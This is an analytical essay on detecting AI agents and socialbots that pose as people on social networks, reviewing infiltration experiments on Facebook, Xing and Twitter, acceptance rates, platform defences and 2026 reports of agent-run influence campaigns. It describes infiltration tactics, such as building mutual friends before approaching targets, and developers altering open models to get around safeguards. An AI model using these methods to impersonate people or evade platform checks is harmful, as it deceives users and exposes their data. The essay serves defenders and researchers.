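# Detecting AI agents that pose as people on social networks: what the socialbot experiments teach

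## What has to be detected, and who can see it

A socialbot is software that controls a social network account and passes it off as a person's. The account has a name, a photograph and some posts, and it sends friend requests to real people. Once people accept, the socialbot's operator can collect email addresses and phone numbers that only friends can see, or spread propaganda within a circle of acquaintances. Between about 2009 and 2016, researchers built their own socialbots to find out how well this works. In one 2011 trial, a Canadian team ran 102 of them on Facebook for eight weeks. These early socialbots were simple. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now allow software to hold a conversation as well, so it is unclear how much of the older knowledge about finding fake accounts still applies.

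### Socialbots and their neighbours

In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, who ran the 2011 trial, define a socialbot as a bot designed to pass as human to other users. This disguise distinguishes it from two other kinds of bot. A declared bot, such as a Twitter account that posts weather forecasts, is openly a machine. A spambot pushes advertisements or malicious links in bulk, and its abnormal behaviour tends to give it away.

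Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, found that security researchers and social scientists use different spellings for different things. Security researchers write "socialbot" and mean a fabricated identity that infiltrates a network by getting real users to accept it as a contact. Social scientists write "social bot" and mean any program that produces content and interacts with people on social media, though they often add the condition that it imitates a person. A percentage of "social bots" may therefore include many harmless accounts. The familiar claim that bots make up more than half of web traffic is even less relevant to detecting fake people, since most of the bots counted are crawlers that index pages for search engines.

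Hijacked accounts and sockpuppets resemble socialbots but need different handling. Koobface, a network of infected computers that Boshmaf and colleagues treat as the closest precedent for their own, hijacked real people's profiles and used them to spread links to malicious software. A hijacked profile has a genuine history and genuine friends, so a detector that looks for new or poorly connected accounts will probably miss it. A sockpuppet is a false identity that a person operates by hand. The Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg reportedly employed hundreds of people to post under invented names.

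Researchers use the term cyborg for accounts that mix human and automated control, such as a person who schedules posts with software or a program whose owner steps in now and then. Nobody has settled how much automation turns one into the other. Gorwa and Guilbeault reported in 2018 that any human involvement was enough to throw off the academic detectors of the time. The makers of Botometer, a widely used Twitter bot detector, described a similar continuum between bots and people in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022).

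### How a scripted bot works, and how an agent works

A scripted bot is a socialbot that follows fixed rules and posts prepared or copied text. The bots in the 2011 trial are a well-documented example. Their software could read from a profile, write to a profile, make a connection or break a connection, and each command was a fixed sequence of these four operations. Each bot had only one command of its own, the status update, which fetched a random quotation from a website and posted it at an arbitrary time. A controller with two states either ran commands or left the bot dormant. A central program sent orders about whom to befriend and took the whole group through the same phases.

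Nothing in this design interprets what other people write. A new friend who asked "do I know you from school?" could expect either no reply or the next quotation. Gorwa and Guilbeault similarly described most social bots of 2018 as posting predetermined messages or copying other users' messages, and as unable to take part in a conversation.

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools, so that it can read, decide and act on a platform over many steps. A surrounding program gives the model a description of the persona and its goal, notes from earlier sessions, and the current contents of a page, such as a feed or a private message. The model returns an action, which might be the text of a reply or a request to view the sender's profile before replying. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next action. The model also adds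 to the notes, so that details the persona has mentioned, such as having a sister, stay consistent months later.

*IO Factory* (2026), a simulation study of influence campaigns, uses the term "AI swarm" for groups of AI agents that keep stable identities and work toward a shared goal. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more strictly. A swarm must have lasting identities and memory, and its members must vary their tone and content while pursuing common objectives. It must also adapt in real time to people's responses and platform cues, need little human oversight, and be able to spread across platforms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) therefore excludes a human who manages several accounts with the help of generative AI, and adds that nobody has yet proved wide deployment of fully autonomous, self-reinforcing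 swarms. Simpler forms are already in use. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of coordinated activity on Telegram, cites documented botnets that run on language models.

Many real accounts probably don't run the full loop. A script can control when an account posts and leave only the wording to a model. Detection research often calls both these accounts and full agents "LLM-driven social bots". *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for instance, tests its detector on one collection of real accounts with model-written posts and on another from a simulation. Model-written posts don't show that a model also chose whom to approach or when to stay quiet, so a good score on such accounts is weaker evidence that the detector works on agents.

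An agent on Facebook still has to read, write, connect and disconnect, the same four operations as in 2011. Signals based on copied text or a rigid timetable should weaken against agents, but those based on the operations themselves, such as how many strangers an account approaches and how many of them refuse, have a better chance of lasting, though that needs testing.

### Three questions that detection often confuses

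Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in the last quarter of 2025. Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Twitter used to report that fewer than 5% of its accounts were fakes or spammers, a figure Elon Musk disputed while buying the company in 2022. These numbers aren't comparable because the companies were counting different things. *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (2022) attributes part of the disagreement over the size of the problem to companies, researchers and journalists using overlapping but slightly different definitions of a bot.

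Three separate questions are involved.

A detector could look for automated accounts. Twitter's *Bot or not* (2020) defined a bot as an automated account, "nothing more or less", and argued that automation by itself was the wrong target. Some automated accounts are useful, such as customer-service bots.

Facebook's rules depend largely on whether an account is deceptive about who runs it. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* requires one account per person, under the name they use in everyday life. Accounts for pets and fictional characters can lead to restrictions.

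*Is it one of many accounts under one operator?* Security researchers call such accounts Sybils when each appears to belong to a different person. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy combines this question with the one about deception. It prohibits networks of inauthentic accounts and pages under common control that aim to deceive the company or its users, or to evade enforcement. The definition does not mention automation.

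| Account | Automated? | Deceptive about who runs it? | One of many under one operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared weather bot | Yes | No | Sometimes, openly |
| One false profile, run by hand | No | Yes | No |
| Persona from a troll farm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hijacked account in a botnet | Partly; the owner may still use it | Yes | Yes |
| Socialbot, whether scripted bot or LLM agent | Yes | Yes | Usually |

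Suppose a troll farm employee writes by hand as ten invented Americans. A detector that looks for machine-like behaviour should clear all ten accounts, and that would be correct, because none of them is automated. But every account still misrepresents who is writing, and the same employer controls all ten.

The difference matters in practice because platforms have lately focused much of their effort on detecting automation. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in October that X now sends a "liveness check" to accounts its systems suspect of being bots. The user submits a selfie video or uses the phone's face or fingerprint reader, which a troll-farm employee could do as easily as anyone else. Reddit asks some suspicious accounts for similar proof, though only in rare cases, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest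 bot crackdown*. One of its methods is the passkey, a login credential that requires a physical action on a device. PPC Land points out that a passkey suggests a human was involved but cannot show whether one person or several stand behind a set of accounts. Conversely, a volunteer moderator who types every comment herself could receive Reddit's label for automated accounts because she uses a small script for routine chores.

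Tools that recognise machine-written text add further confusion. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) separates detection at the level of the account, the content and the campaign, and a result at one level does not carry over to another. Detecting that a model wrote a post leaves all three questions open, because many real people now use models to draft or polish their posts.

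Researchers moved some time ago from judging accounts one by one toward looking for coordination, meaning similarities in timing, targets or content that independent users would be unlikely to show. According to *TeleTwin*, they did so because sophisticated operations mix automated and human-run accounts, so a search for automation finds only part of the operation.

### What each observer sees

The platform has by far the best view, because its servers handle everything an account does, including what never appears in public. In 2011 Facebook's engineers reported that their Immune System, the software that screens activity for abuse, checked every read and write action, 25 billion a day. Boshmaf and colleagues reproduced that summary in their slides. A platform also holds sign-up details, network addresses, private messages, and browser fingerprints, which are combinations of settings that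 can identify a machine. It can use such data to detect, for example, forty accounts logging in from one device.

The platform also has a record of the friend requests that people turned down. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) used logs from Renren, then the largest social network in China. In a sample of 1,000 confirmed Sybils and 1,000 normal users, recipients accepted on average 79% of the normal users' friend requests and 26% of the Sybils'. An outsider could not have calculated either figure, because a refused request leaves no public trace.

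Even so, a platform cannot see everything. Careful operators can disguise their network addresses. When a campaign spans several platforms, each company sees only part of it, and server logs cannot show with certainty whether a person or a model chose the last click. Platforms may also have less incentive to detect fake accounts, since Schroeder and colleagues note that these accounts can inflate the engagement figures on which a platform's revenue depends.

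An outside researcher works from what the platform publishes or lets others download. When access is good, this is roughly the data *TRACE-Bot* uses, including the profile fields (name, biography, creation date, declared location), the counts of followers and likes, the text of the posts, and the order in which original posts, replies and reposts appeared. Researchers can often collect some of the connections between accounts too, but not devices, sign-in emails or network addresses. Gorwa and Guilbeault wrote in 2018 that Facebook's public interface offered too little even for ordinary bot studies, so nearly all the published work was about Twitter. The labels that academic detectors learn from can also be wrong, because they come from human coders, and people are not especially good at spotting bots.

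Twitter used these limits to dismiss outside estimates. *Bot or not* called detection from public account details "an extremely limited approach", and warned that an account with a missing photograph or an odd username may belong to a dissident, or to someone who accepted the site's suggested name. That criticism is sound as far as it goes, but outsiders could not check Twitter's own figures either, because the company had declined to disclose its internal signals. Twitter argued in *Our Approach Bots Misinformation* that disclosure would help people get around them. Researchers do have one advantage over any single company because they can follow a campaign from one platform to another, as recent work did with Telegram and other networks before the 2024 US election.

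An ordinary user sees one profile and one conversation, perhaps with a few mutual friends. On Reddit the user may also see an [App] label, which marks permitted automation. Anyone who sees it knows "you're interacting with a machine", the company's chief executive wrote in an announcement quoted by Social Media Today. A missing label is little evidence that an account is human, since the operator of a socialbot has no reason to register it. The user can't see the other thirty-nine accounts on the same device, and so can hardly judge whether one operator controls them all. The user can, however, ask a question and weigh the answer, which an outside researcher who reads only public posts cannot. A company's security team can compare what many users see if employees report the requests they receive.

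### The order of the work

A defender should first assess exposure, meaning how readily the people in her care accept strangers, because that limits what any fake account can achieve, whatever software runs it. Next she needs to know how current agents behave, which determines what traces they leave, and what they cost to run, which determines how many accounts an operator can afford to lose. She should choose signals only after that, and only from data she can get. A university can't use even the best signal in Renren's logs, because it has no access to them.

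Most signals give a score, so somebody has to set the threshold above which an account counts as suspect. That threshold also determines how many real people the detector will flag by mistake. The last step is therefore to verify the flagged accounts, preferably with evidence that the detector did not use. PPC Land reported an example of the harm from skipping this step. In a reply to Reddit's announcement, a woman wrote that Instagram had wrongly flagged her account as automated and that she never got it back, even though she had sent in videos of herself.

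## How often people accepted socialbots

Researchers measured exposure by sending connection requests from fake accounts to real people and counting how many accepted. The share who accept is the account's acceptance rate, and several of the papers call each acceptance an infiltration. The main trials appeared between 2009 and 2015. They differ considerably in size and in the people contacted, and the best-known figures ("up to 80%", "up to 70%") come from the most favourable cases.

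### Strangers and friends of friends on Facebook

In 2011, Boshmaf and colleagues ran the largest of the Facebook trials. They chose Facebook partly because it seemed hard to infiltrate. People used it mainly to keep up with friends and family they knew offline, and the team expected the company's Immune System to be a serious obstacle. The team made the 102 profiles by hand, 49 male and 53 female.

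When the bots had only one another as friends, they sent requests to 5,053 randomly chosen people, and 976 (19.3%) accepted. Bots with female profiles were accepted more often than those with male profiles (22.3% against 15.9%). About 86% of those who accepted did so within three days. People with many friends were more likely to accept. In his 2015 thesis, *Security analysis of malicious socialbots on the web*, Boshmaf again stressed that some users are more likely to be victims because of their place in the network, and he built a detector based on that observation.

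The 19.3% acceptance rate may well overstate the rate for Facebook users as a whole. The researchers drew profile numbers at random, but they dropped anyone whose friends list was hidden or empty. People who hide their friends list are probably also more careful about strangers.

Over the following six weeks, the bots sent friend requests to 3,517 people from their extended networks, meaning friends of people who had already accepted. Of these, 1,921 (54.6%) accepted. The rate rose with the number of friends a bot and a person had in common, and reached about 80% among people who shared the most, which is the source of the often-repeated 80% figure. Another 331 people in these networks sent requests to the bots unprompted. The acceptances were spread across many bots, with 70% going to the 86% of bots that were each accepted by no more than 50 people.

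Boshmaf and colleagues attribute the jump from 19% to 55% to triadic closure, the tendency of two people with a common acquaintance to become connected themselves. They cite earlier work in which common connections roughly tripled the chance of acceptance, which is close to their own ratio of 2.8. But the people in the second phase also differed from those in the first in other ways. They were all friends of somebody who accepts strangers, and friends tend to resemble each other. They probably also had more friends than average, since popular people appear on more friends lists, and people with more friends had already proved more likely to accept. The bots also had real friends on their profiles by then. Mutual friends probably do raise acceptance, but we don't know how much of the jump they explain, because nobody randomly assigned which people shared a friend with a bot.

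The published acceptance counts don't add up. The two phases total 2,897 (976 + 1,921), but the paper reports 3,055 acceptances out of 8,570 requests, which is 158 more. The Register's *Army of 'socialbots' steal gigabytes of Facebook user data* (2011) reported 2,079 acceptances, or 59%, for the second phase, and adding the first phase's 976 gives exactly 3,055. Most likely, the researchers revised the second-phase count but didn't update the total. The discrepancy matters little, because second-phase acceptance rates of 55% and 59% have the same practical meaning.

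### What an accepted bot could read

Before the trial, a stranger could see an email address on 2.4% of the profiles of people who later accepted a bot, and afterwards the bots could see one on 71.8%. The share of profiles with a visible birth date rose from 3.5% to 72.4%, with a phone number from 0.9% to 21.1%, and with a postal address from 0.9% to 19.0%.

People who accepted a bot also exposed their friends, who had never dealt with one. The share of these 1,085,785 friends whose birth dates the bots could read rose from 4.5% to 53.8%, presumably because many had let friends of friends see them. Slides by Boshmaf, Muslukhov and Beznosov put the total at 48,810 birth dates before and 580,649 after. Contact details leaked much less, with visible email addresses rising from 2.6% to 4.1% and phone numbers from 1.0% to 1.5%.

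Two published figures about the trial need correcting. The Register wrote that the bots stole 250 gigabytes of personal information, but in the paper that figure is the total inbound traffic, which would include everything else on the pages the bots loaded. The University of British Columbia announced that the team had harvested 46,500 email addresses. Going by the paper's percentages, roughly 28,000 of these were already open to any stranger, so the infiltration itself added about 18,000, which is still a lot for simple scripts running for eight weeks.

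### What Facebook's defences caught

Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts, all with female profiles. When the researchers logged in to the blocked accounts by hand, a pop-up message indicated that users had flagged them as spam. Boshmaf and colleagues saw no sign that the Immune System had detected an organised campaign. In an earlier pilot, Facebook had blocked 93% of 15 profiles that posted no updates and started with no friends. The researchers inferred that blocking depended heavily on how an account looked to the people it approached. This is only a reasonable guess, because the pilot was small and differed from the trial in several ways.

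The researchers also note that Facebook's own engineers had written that fake accounts spread little because they "are not central nodes in the graph and lack trusted connections". If the company believed this, it had little reason to worry about a fake account that behaved quietly. But by the end of the trial the bots had about three thousand real connections, so the assumption no longer held for them.

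Facebook disputed the result, telling The Register that the bots had done unrealistically well because they connected from a trusted university address. It also said its records showed a higher success rate for its defences than the researchers had reported, but gave no figure. The objection about the address is serious, because all the bots ran on one machine and a criminal operator would not normally have access to a trusted university address. The objection about the success rate is hard to judge. A company spokesman had described one system that blocks suspicious friend requests and another that disables fake accounts, so Facebook may have counted blocked requests where the researchers counted blocked accounts. In either case, the 20% figure covers only one set of accounts, run from one place on one platform.

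In *Organizational Intrusion*, a 2012 study from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, Elishar, Fire and colleagues ended their infiltration when Facebook blocked a bot because too few people were accepting its requests. By 2012, then, outside researchers were already running into a defence that used refused requests and didn't need users to file complaints.

### Employees of chosen firms

A security team cares more about its own staff than about random strangers. The Ben-Gurion group studied employees in a series of papers whose first author, Aviad Elyashar, is spelled Elishar in the earliest. The group began with two technology firms in *Homing Socialbots* (Elyashar, Fire and colleagues, 2013), reasoning that people there should know the risks better than most. *Guided Socialbots* (Elyashar, Fire and colleagues) extended the work to more firms and to Xing, a professional network used mainly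 in German-speaking countries.

The researchers first collected the public profiles of people who listed the firm as a current or past employer, along with the friendships among them. They picked ten of them at random as targets. A single bot then befriended about fifty well-connected strangers to make its profile look established, and next approached the targets' friends inside the firm. It approached the targets last, when it already had mutual friends at the firm with most or all of them.

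On Facebook, 5, 7 and 4 of the ten targets accepted at three firms. Pooled, that is 16 of 30, or 53%. A 95% interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. By Wilson's method, which suits small samples, with *p* = 16/30, *n* = 30 and *z* = 1.96, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.597 ± 0.190) / 1.128,

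or about 36% to 70%. The differences between the three firms are no larger than chance would often produce, so the "up to 70%" in the group's summaries tells us little about the firm where it occurred.

Even this wide interval is probably too narrow. It was calculated as if the thirty decisions were independent, but the ten people in each firm saw the same profile and often had the same colleagues in common with it. It also leaves out a fourth firm, because Facebook disabled that bot before the attempt was finished. An estimate of how often planned attempts succeed should arguably include ten more failures, which gives 16 of 40, or 40%, with an interval of about 26% to 55%. The researchers suspect that the fourth bot failed because its profile placed it more than 4,000 kilometres from most of the firm's employees, but this is a hypothesis based on one case.

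The chance that somebody accepts may matter more to the firm than the rate per person. If ten employees decide independently and each has a 20% chance of accepting, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Halving the acceptance rate to 10% would still leave a 65% chance that at least one accepts. Training that makes staff somewhat more careful is therefore unlikely to keep a patient operator out, although it reduces how many colleagues the account can reach.

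The papers emphasize mutual friends. Elyashar and colleagues first put the threshold for acceptance at seven shared friends, then raised it to seventeen because 7 of the 10 targets above that number accepted. Their table only weakly supports either threshold. Of the 14 Facebook targets who shared fewer than seven friends with the bot, 7 accepted (50%), and of the 16 who shared seven or more, 9 accepted (56%). All 30 shared at least four colleagues with the bot, so the comparison can't rule out that the first few shared friends make a large difference. But the claim that acceptance would have been much lower if the bots hadn't first gained mutual friends is untested, because no bot sent requests to a comparable group of employees without doing so.

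### Where employees checked

The results on Xing were more mixed. The group ran five bots there, and two finished. One posed as a freelance coach, and 2 of its 10 targets at an oil and gas producer accepted its request. It also did poorly with their colleagues, though 25 of the 61 people who did not accept had accounts that Xing showed as inactive, so many of them may never have seen the request. The other bot that finished posed as a recruiter at a technology company, and 6 of its 10 targets at a food company accepted.

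The three bots that failed had all claimed to work for a particular real company. One claimed to work at the firm it was trying to enter, a large maker of software and electronics. Several people there looked the name up in the company's personnel software and did not find it, and some wrote to the account saying they knew it was fake. Xing blocked it a few days later, after 22 of 85 people in the firm had accepted. The other two claimed jobs at companies that were not targets, but sent many of their early requests to people at those companies, who also checked. Xing blocked both bots before they had built up their fifty contacts.

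These accounts were exposed because they made a claim that the recipient could check against a record the operator did not control. The check required no skill at spotting bots, and a more fluent bot would also have failed it. However, it can't catch an account that makes no such claim. The recruiter claimed nothing that the food company's staff could look up in their own directory, and it did three times as well as the coach.

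Across both networks, four of the nine bots lost their accounts before finishing their task. The employee study's main acceptance rates cover only the other five.

### What acceptance revealed about a firm

The 2012 study instead measured how much more an operator can learn about an organisation once some of its employees have accepted a bot's friend request. Elishar and colleagues first mapped two firms from a Facebook account with no friends, which could read only public information. A bot for each firm then befriended employees, and the researchers mapped the firm again from the bot's account. Elyashar (2016), in *The Security of Organizations and Individuals in Online Social Networks*, added a third firm.

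| Firm | Employees who accepted | Employees found, before and after | Friendships found, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 57 of 126 | 309, then 330 (+7%) | 1,859, then 2,199 (+18%) |
| Technology integrator | 60 of 107 | 413, then 469 (+14%) | 3,536, then 3,831 (+8%) |
| Telecommunications software company | 25 of 56 | 1,484, then 1,675 (+13%) | 19,484, then 23,823 (+22%) |

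The gains were modest, since an account with no friends could already see roughly nine-tenths of the employees the researchers found. Some of the new names may have appeared only because time passed between the two crawls. The researchers also tested whether the better map helped to identify managers, who tend to be central in a firm's friendship network. At the first two firms, the share of managers among the twenty most central employees did not change.

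So for this kind of reconnaissance, what employees published mattered more than whom they accepted. The small gain was still of some use to an attacker. When the group later targeted individuals at the first two firms, it used a map with exactly the same number of employees and friendships as the one its earlier bots had produced, which suggests that it was the same map.

### A false analyst, cloned friends and a crowd on Twitter

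The security consultant Thomas Ryan created Robin Sage, a fictitious Navy cyberthreat analyst, on Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter. According to IT World Canada's *Fake femme fatale shows social network risks*, he gave her degrees from MIT and an attractive, slightly flirtatious manner, and connected her with about 300 people, including members of the US military and intelligence agencies. The abstract of his 2010 Black Hat talk, *Getting In Bed With Robin Sage*, lists gender, occupation, credentials and existing friends as the factors he wanted to study. Because one profile combined all four, their effects can't be separated. The sources also don't report how many requests were sent, so the acceptance rate is unknown. Since Ryan seems to have made the connections himself, Robin Sage was a sockpuppet, not a socialbot. The case does establish that professional security training doesn't reliably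 protect people, which agrees with the results at the technology firms.

In 2009, Bilge and colleagues copied the profiles of real people and sent requests from the copies to those people's existing contacts. Boshmaf and colleagues report that more than 60% of the contacts accepted in every case, against about 20% for fake profiles of strangers. Bilge and colleagues also recreated people's profiles on a second network where they had no account, and contacted friends who used both networks. Cloning a friend is close to the most a profile alone can achieve, because the recipient has good reason to trust the name. The friend-of-a-friend bots of 2011 came near the same rate without impersonating anyone.

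Twitter works differently, because users can follow each other without permission. Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues therefore counted followers instead of acceptances in *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter*. They ran 120 bots for 30 days and aimed them at three groups of 200 people: random users, software developers, and software developers connected to one another. Twitter suspended 38 of the bots. Altogether the bots gained 4,601 follows from 1,952 users, and 1,187 users replied to them, mentioned them, or shared or liked their posts. The three groups contained only 600 people, so at least two-thirds of the followers came from outside them. Some of those followers may well have been bots, or people who follow anyone hoping to be followed back.

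Freitas and colleagues designed their study well, systematically varying the bots' gender, activity and way of writing and calculating how much of the variation in followers each factor explained. Activity explained by far the most, 49% to 73% depending on the group. Gender mattered noticeably only among the connected developers, where it explained about a fifth. That group was also the hardest for the bots to enter, while the developers without such ties were the easiest.

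How the bots wrote made little difference overall to how readily people followed them. Half of the bots only reposted other people's tweets. The other half also posted sentences from a Markov generator, a simple statistical program that picks each word based on the words just before it and so often produces half-finished nonsense, such as "take me to fernandos and you'll see". But Twitter more often suspended the bots that used the generator, and the analysis of what worked covers only the bots that weren't suspended, so bad writing hurt the bots somewhat more than their follower counts show.

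### What a click on "accept" proves

People can accept a friend request without believing that a real person sent it, so these results don't show that half of all people will mistake a bot for a person when they share a friend or two with it. Accepting takes one click, and some people do it to collect contacts. When one of the Ben-Gurion bots approached 58 strangers with more than 1,000 Facebook friends each, 33 accepted, and over twenty days another 96 people sent it friend requests unprompted. On Xing, well-connected strangers accepted 284 of 453 requests. Many of these people would probably have accepted anybody, and may never have looked at the profile.

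The bots also said very little. The Ben-Gurion bots, with their photographs, "likes" and commonplace posts, were hardly more talkative than those of 2011. None of the Facebook trials measured whether a person who accepted would go on to answer a message, open a file or discuss their work. Acceptance is enough for an operator who wants to copy email addresses, but not for one who wants to change a person's mind or talk an employee into revealing something, and the trials contain hardly any evidence about what happens after acceptance. The replies and mentions on Twitter show that some people will interact with a bot in public, but not that they came to trust it.

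An LLM agent's main advantage over a scripted bot is conversation, but people in these trials decided whether to connect before any conversation took place. About a fifth of strangers and more than half of friends of friends accepted requests from scripted bots. An agent can send the same request from the same sort of profile, so there is no reason to expect it to do worse with the same people. It might do better, since it could tailor the profile to the recipient or send a plausible note with the request, and its posts would certainly read better than a Markov generator's. But the Twitter results suggest that many people pay little attention to an account's writing when they decide whether to connect. If so, good writing would help less at this stage than later.

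### What depended on people and what on Facebook

People may have become more careful since these trials, which took place when Facebook was younger and stories about bots were rarer. *LinkedOut?* (Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill, 2024) provides more recent, partial evidence from a study of racial discrimination. The researchers created more than 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles with photographs from an image generator. The profiles sent connection requests to real users whom LinkedIn recommended in or near Washington, D.C., and the largest city of every US state. According to The Journalist's Resource, users accepted 26% of the requests from white profiles and 23% of those from profiles of Black men.

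| Source | Network | Who received the requests | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boshmaf and colleagues | Facebook | Random strangers | 19% |
| Evsyukova and colleagues | LinkedIn | Strangers with a similar job, college or employer | 23% to 26% |
| Elyashar and colleagues | Xing | Twenty chosen employees, after their colleagues | 40% |
| Elyashar | Facebook | Employees of three firms | 49% |
| Elyashar and colleagues | Facebook | Thirty chosen employees, after their colleagues | 53% |
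| Boshmaf and colleagues | Facebook | Friends of people who had accepted | 55% |

Acceptance rates for strangers were surprisingly similar across studies. Bilge and colleagues found about 20% in 2009, the Facebook trial found 19% in 2011, and the LinkedIn experiment, more than a decade later, found about a quarter. Yang and colleagues measured 26% for real Sybils on Renren. The similarity is partly luck, because the networks have different customs and LinkedIn users expect to hear from people they don't know. Still, a defender without her own measurements could reasonably assume that between a fifth and a quarter of people accept a presentable stranger, and that the share roughly doubles when they have mutual friends. The second estimate is less secure, because all the evidence for it is more than ten years old and comes from two research groups.

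Other results were specific to Facebook in 2011. The sharp rise in visible birth dates depended on what the site then let friends, and friends of friends, see, and on which of those settings people had not changed. The bots moved from one person to the next through friends lists that any member could read. A defender should check the current settings on the platform her staff use rather than assume that the 71.8% for email addresses and the 53.8% for birth dates still apply.

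The blocking rate is the most outdated result. Platforms now stop most of the fake accounts they find before anyone receives a request from them. Prospect's *LinkedIn is the fakest platform of them all* cites LinkedIn's figures for 2024: it stopped 80.6 million fake accounts at registration, later removed 19.7 million on its own initiative, and removed 265,700 after users complained. Complaints therefore accounted for about 0.3% of the total, whereas in the 2011 trial they apparently led to all of the removals. These figures don't include the fake accounts LinkedIn missed, and the 400 profiles in the discrimination experiment evidently lasted long enough to send their requests. A registration filter also catches mostly crude, mass-produced accounts, and may be less effective against a few dozen carefully made profiles like those of 2011.

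### The missing trial, and the matter of consent

The obvious next experiment is to give LLM agents profiles, have them request connections, and count how many people accept, with scripted bots for comparison. A search for such a trial from 2024 to 2026 found none. The closest case is an anecdote in Wired's *My AI Agent ‘Cofounder’ Conquered LinkedIn. Then It Got Banned*. The agent, Kyle Law, was the nominal chief executive of HurumoAI, a startup that a podcaster founded in July 2025 and staffed almost entirely with AI agents. According to the headline, the agent did well on LinkedIn before it was banned. This makes it plausible that an agent can build a network on its own, but an acceptance rate can't be estimated from one account backed by a journalist.

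Ethics may be one reason for the gap. Nobody who accepted a socialbot had agreed to take part in research, and each team justified this differently. Boshmaf and colleagues had approval from their university's behavioural research ethics board. They argued that realistic experiments with minimal risk are the only reliable way to learn whether an attack is feasible, and they encrypted and anonymised the data and deleted it after the analysis. Elyashar and colleagues reported that Ben-Gurion University did not require ethics committee approval. They collected only public data in their first crawl and, unlike Boshmaf's team, avoided recognisable photographs of real people. Freitas and colleagues reasoned that a few thousand links are negligible on a network the size of Twitter, that anyone could unfollow a bot, and that the bots posted no spam. They deleted the accounts after the month-long experiment.

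The argument for the trials is that real operators were already using socialbots, and that nobody would otherwise have known how often people accepted them. That argument is weakest for the million or so friends of the people who accepted a bot in the Facebook trial. The bots read these friends' profiles without their having any say, while the people who clicked "accept" had at least made a choice, even if on false information. In the employee studies, workers fooled by a bot might also have had to answer for it if their firm had found out.

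These objections are stronger for LLM agents. A scripted bot deceived people with a photograph and a name, but a useful trial of agents would have to let them hold private conversations, perhaps for weeks, with people who believe they are making a friend. An ethics board would be right to hesitate over that. An employer is in a better position than a university to run a test. It can tell staff in advance that test requests will arrive at some point in the year, as many firms already do with test phishing emails, and record only how many people accept and how many report the request. People who expect a test will be more careful than usual, so the acceptance rate would be somewhat low, but it would describe the firm's own employees on current platforms.

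## What deployed AI agents do that scripted bots did not

Nearly all the evidence on how LLM agents behave on social networks comes from operations that a platform, a model developer or a newspaper uncovered. Unlike in the trials of 2009 to 2015, nobody chose the targets at random or counted refusals, and each company can describe only what passed through its own systems. On the other hand, most of these operators were not researchers and had their own purposes.

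Only some of the accounts were full LLM agents. For others, a model wrote the posts or the software that controlled the accounts. Journalists tend to call all of them "AI-powered".

### The campaigns in The New York Times

On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had let AI agents run fake accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* summarised the investigation the next day. Hundreds of agents opened networks of fake accounts, thousands in total, on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, and filled them with false information about politics and current events.

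The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, and American officials said developers had altered the models to get around safeguards. The officials described the campaigns as among the first in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. US intelligence agencies and outside experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private firms in Israel.

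The Jerusalem Post gives no separate figures for the Chinese and Iranian groups, and it doesn't explain how anyone first noticed the accounts, the detail most useful to a defender. It is also unclear how long the accounts survived and whether real people replied to them. The summary supports only the claims that agents can open and run accounts on the large platforms and that state-backed groups have tried this.

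One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, is a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It built its agents on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said that the company bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to agents, but that only about 1,000 were operational. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement. Ahead of the Israeli elections, they published material for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Sellek said the agents were not very successful.

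IntelEye's agents did not handle every stage, since the company bought its accounts ready-made. Nobody has explained why 9,000 of those accounts are missing, and the reason matters for detection. If the platforms disabled them once agents took over, that would be strong evidence that existing defences work against agents. But the accounts may have been dead already when IntelEye bought them, or the company may never have switched them on, and in those cases their absence would not be evidence either way.

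Sellek told the newspaper that IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns" and that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Posting on both sides of an election fits that explanation, but it would also fit a firm that wants to demonstrate a product to customers of any party. Even if the explanation is true, the people who read the comments had not agreed to take part, and neither had those who accepted a socialbot in 2011. The academic teams at least published acceptance and blocking rates that others could use.

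### Two partial matches in Meta's report

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) came out on 27 August, three weeks before the newspaper's investigation. It describes an Iranian network of 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that posed as Americans, including activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators connected only through American and Canadian addresses, ran political meme pages, and tagged journalists and politicians, hoping to collaborate with them. Meta found the network through an internal investigation.

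The public descriptions don't establish that this network is the Iranian campaign reported in The New York Times, and several details count against it. Meta writes that AI generated some of the network's content, but mentions neither agents nor a particular model. The network had 35 accounts, while the newspaper reported thousands, although those were spread over several groups and platforms. In the same report, Meta said it had not yet seen threat actors deploy agentic AI "extensively at scale". The Jerusalem Post quotes Meta on a "technically significant development", but that phrase comes from a passage about automated content production, and Meta's example there is Israeli. Meta also removed two other Iranian networks in the same period, one aimed at African countries and one at Azerbaijan. Until somebody publishes evidence of a link, the 79,400 followers shouldn't be cited as the audience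 of an agent-run campaign.

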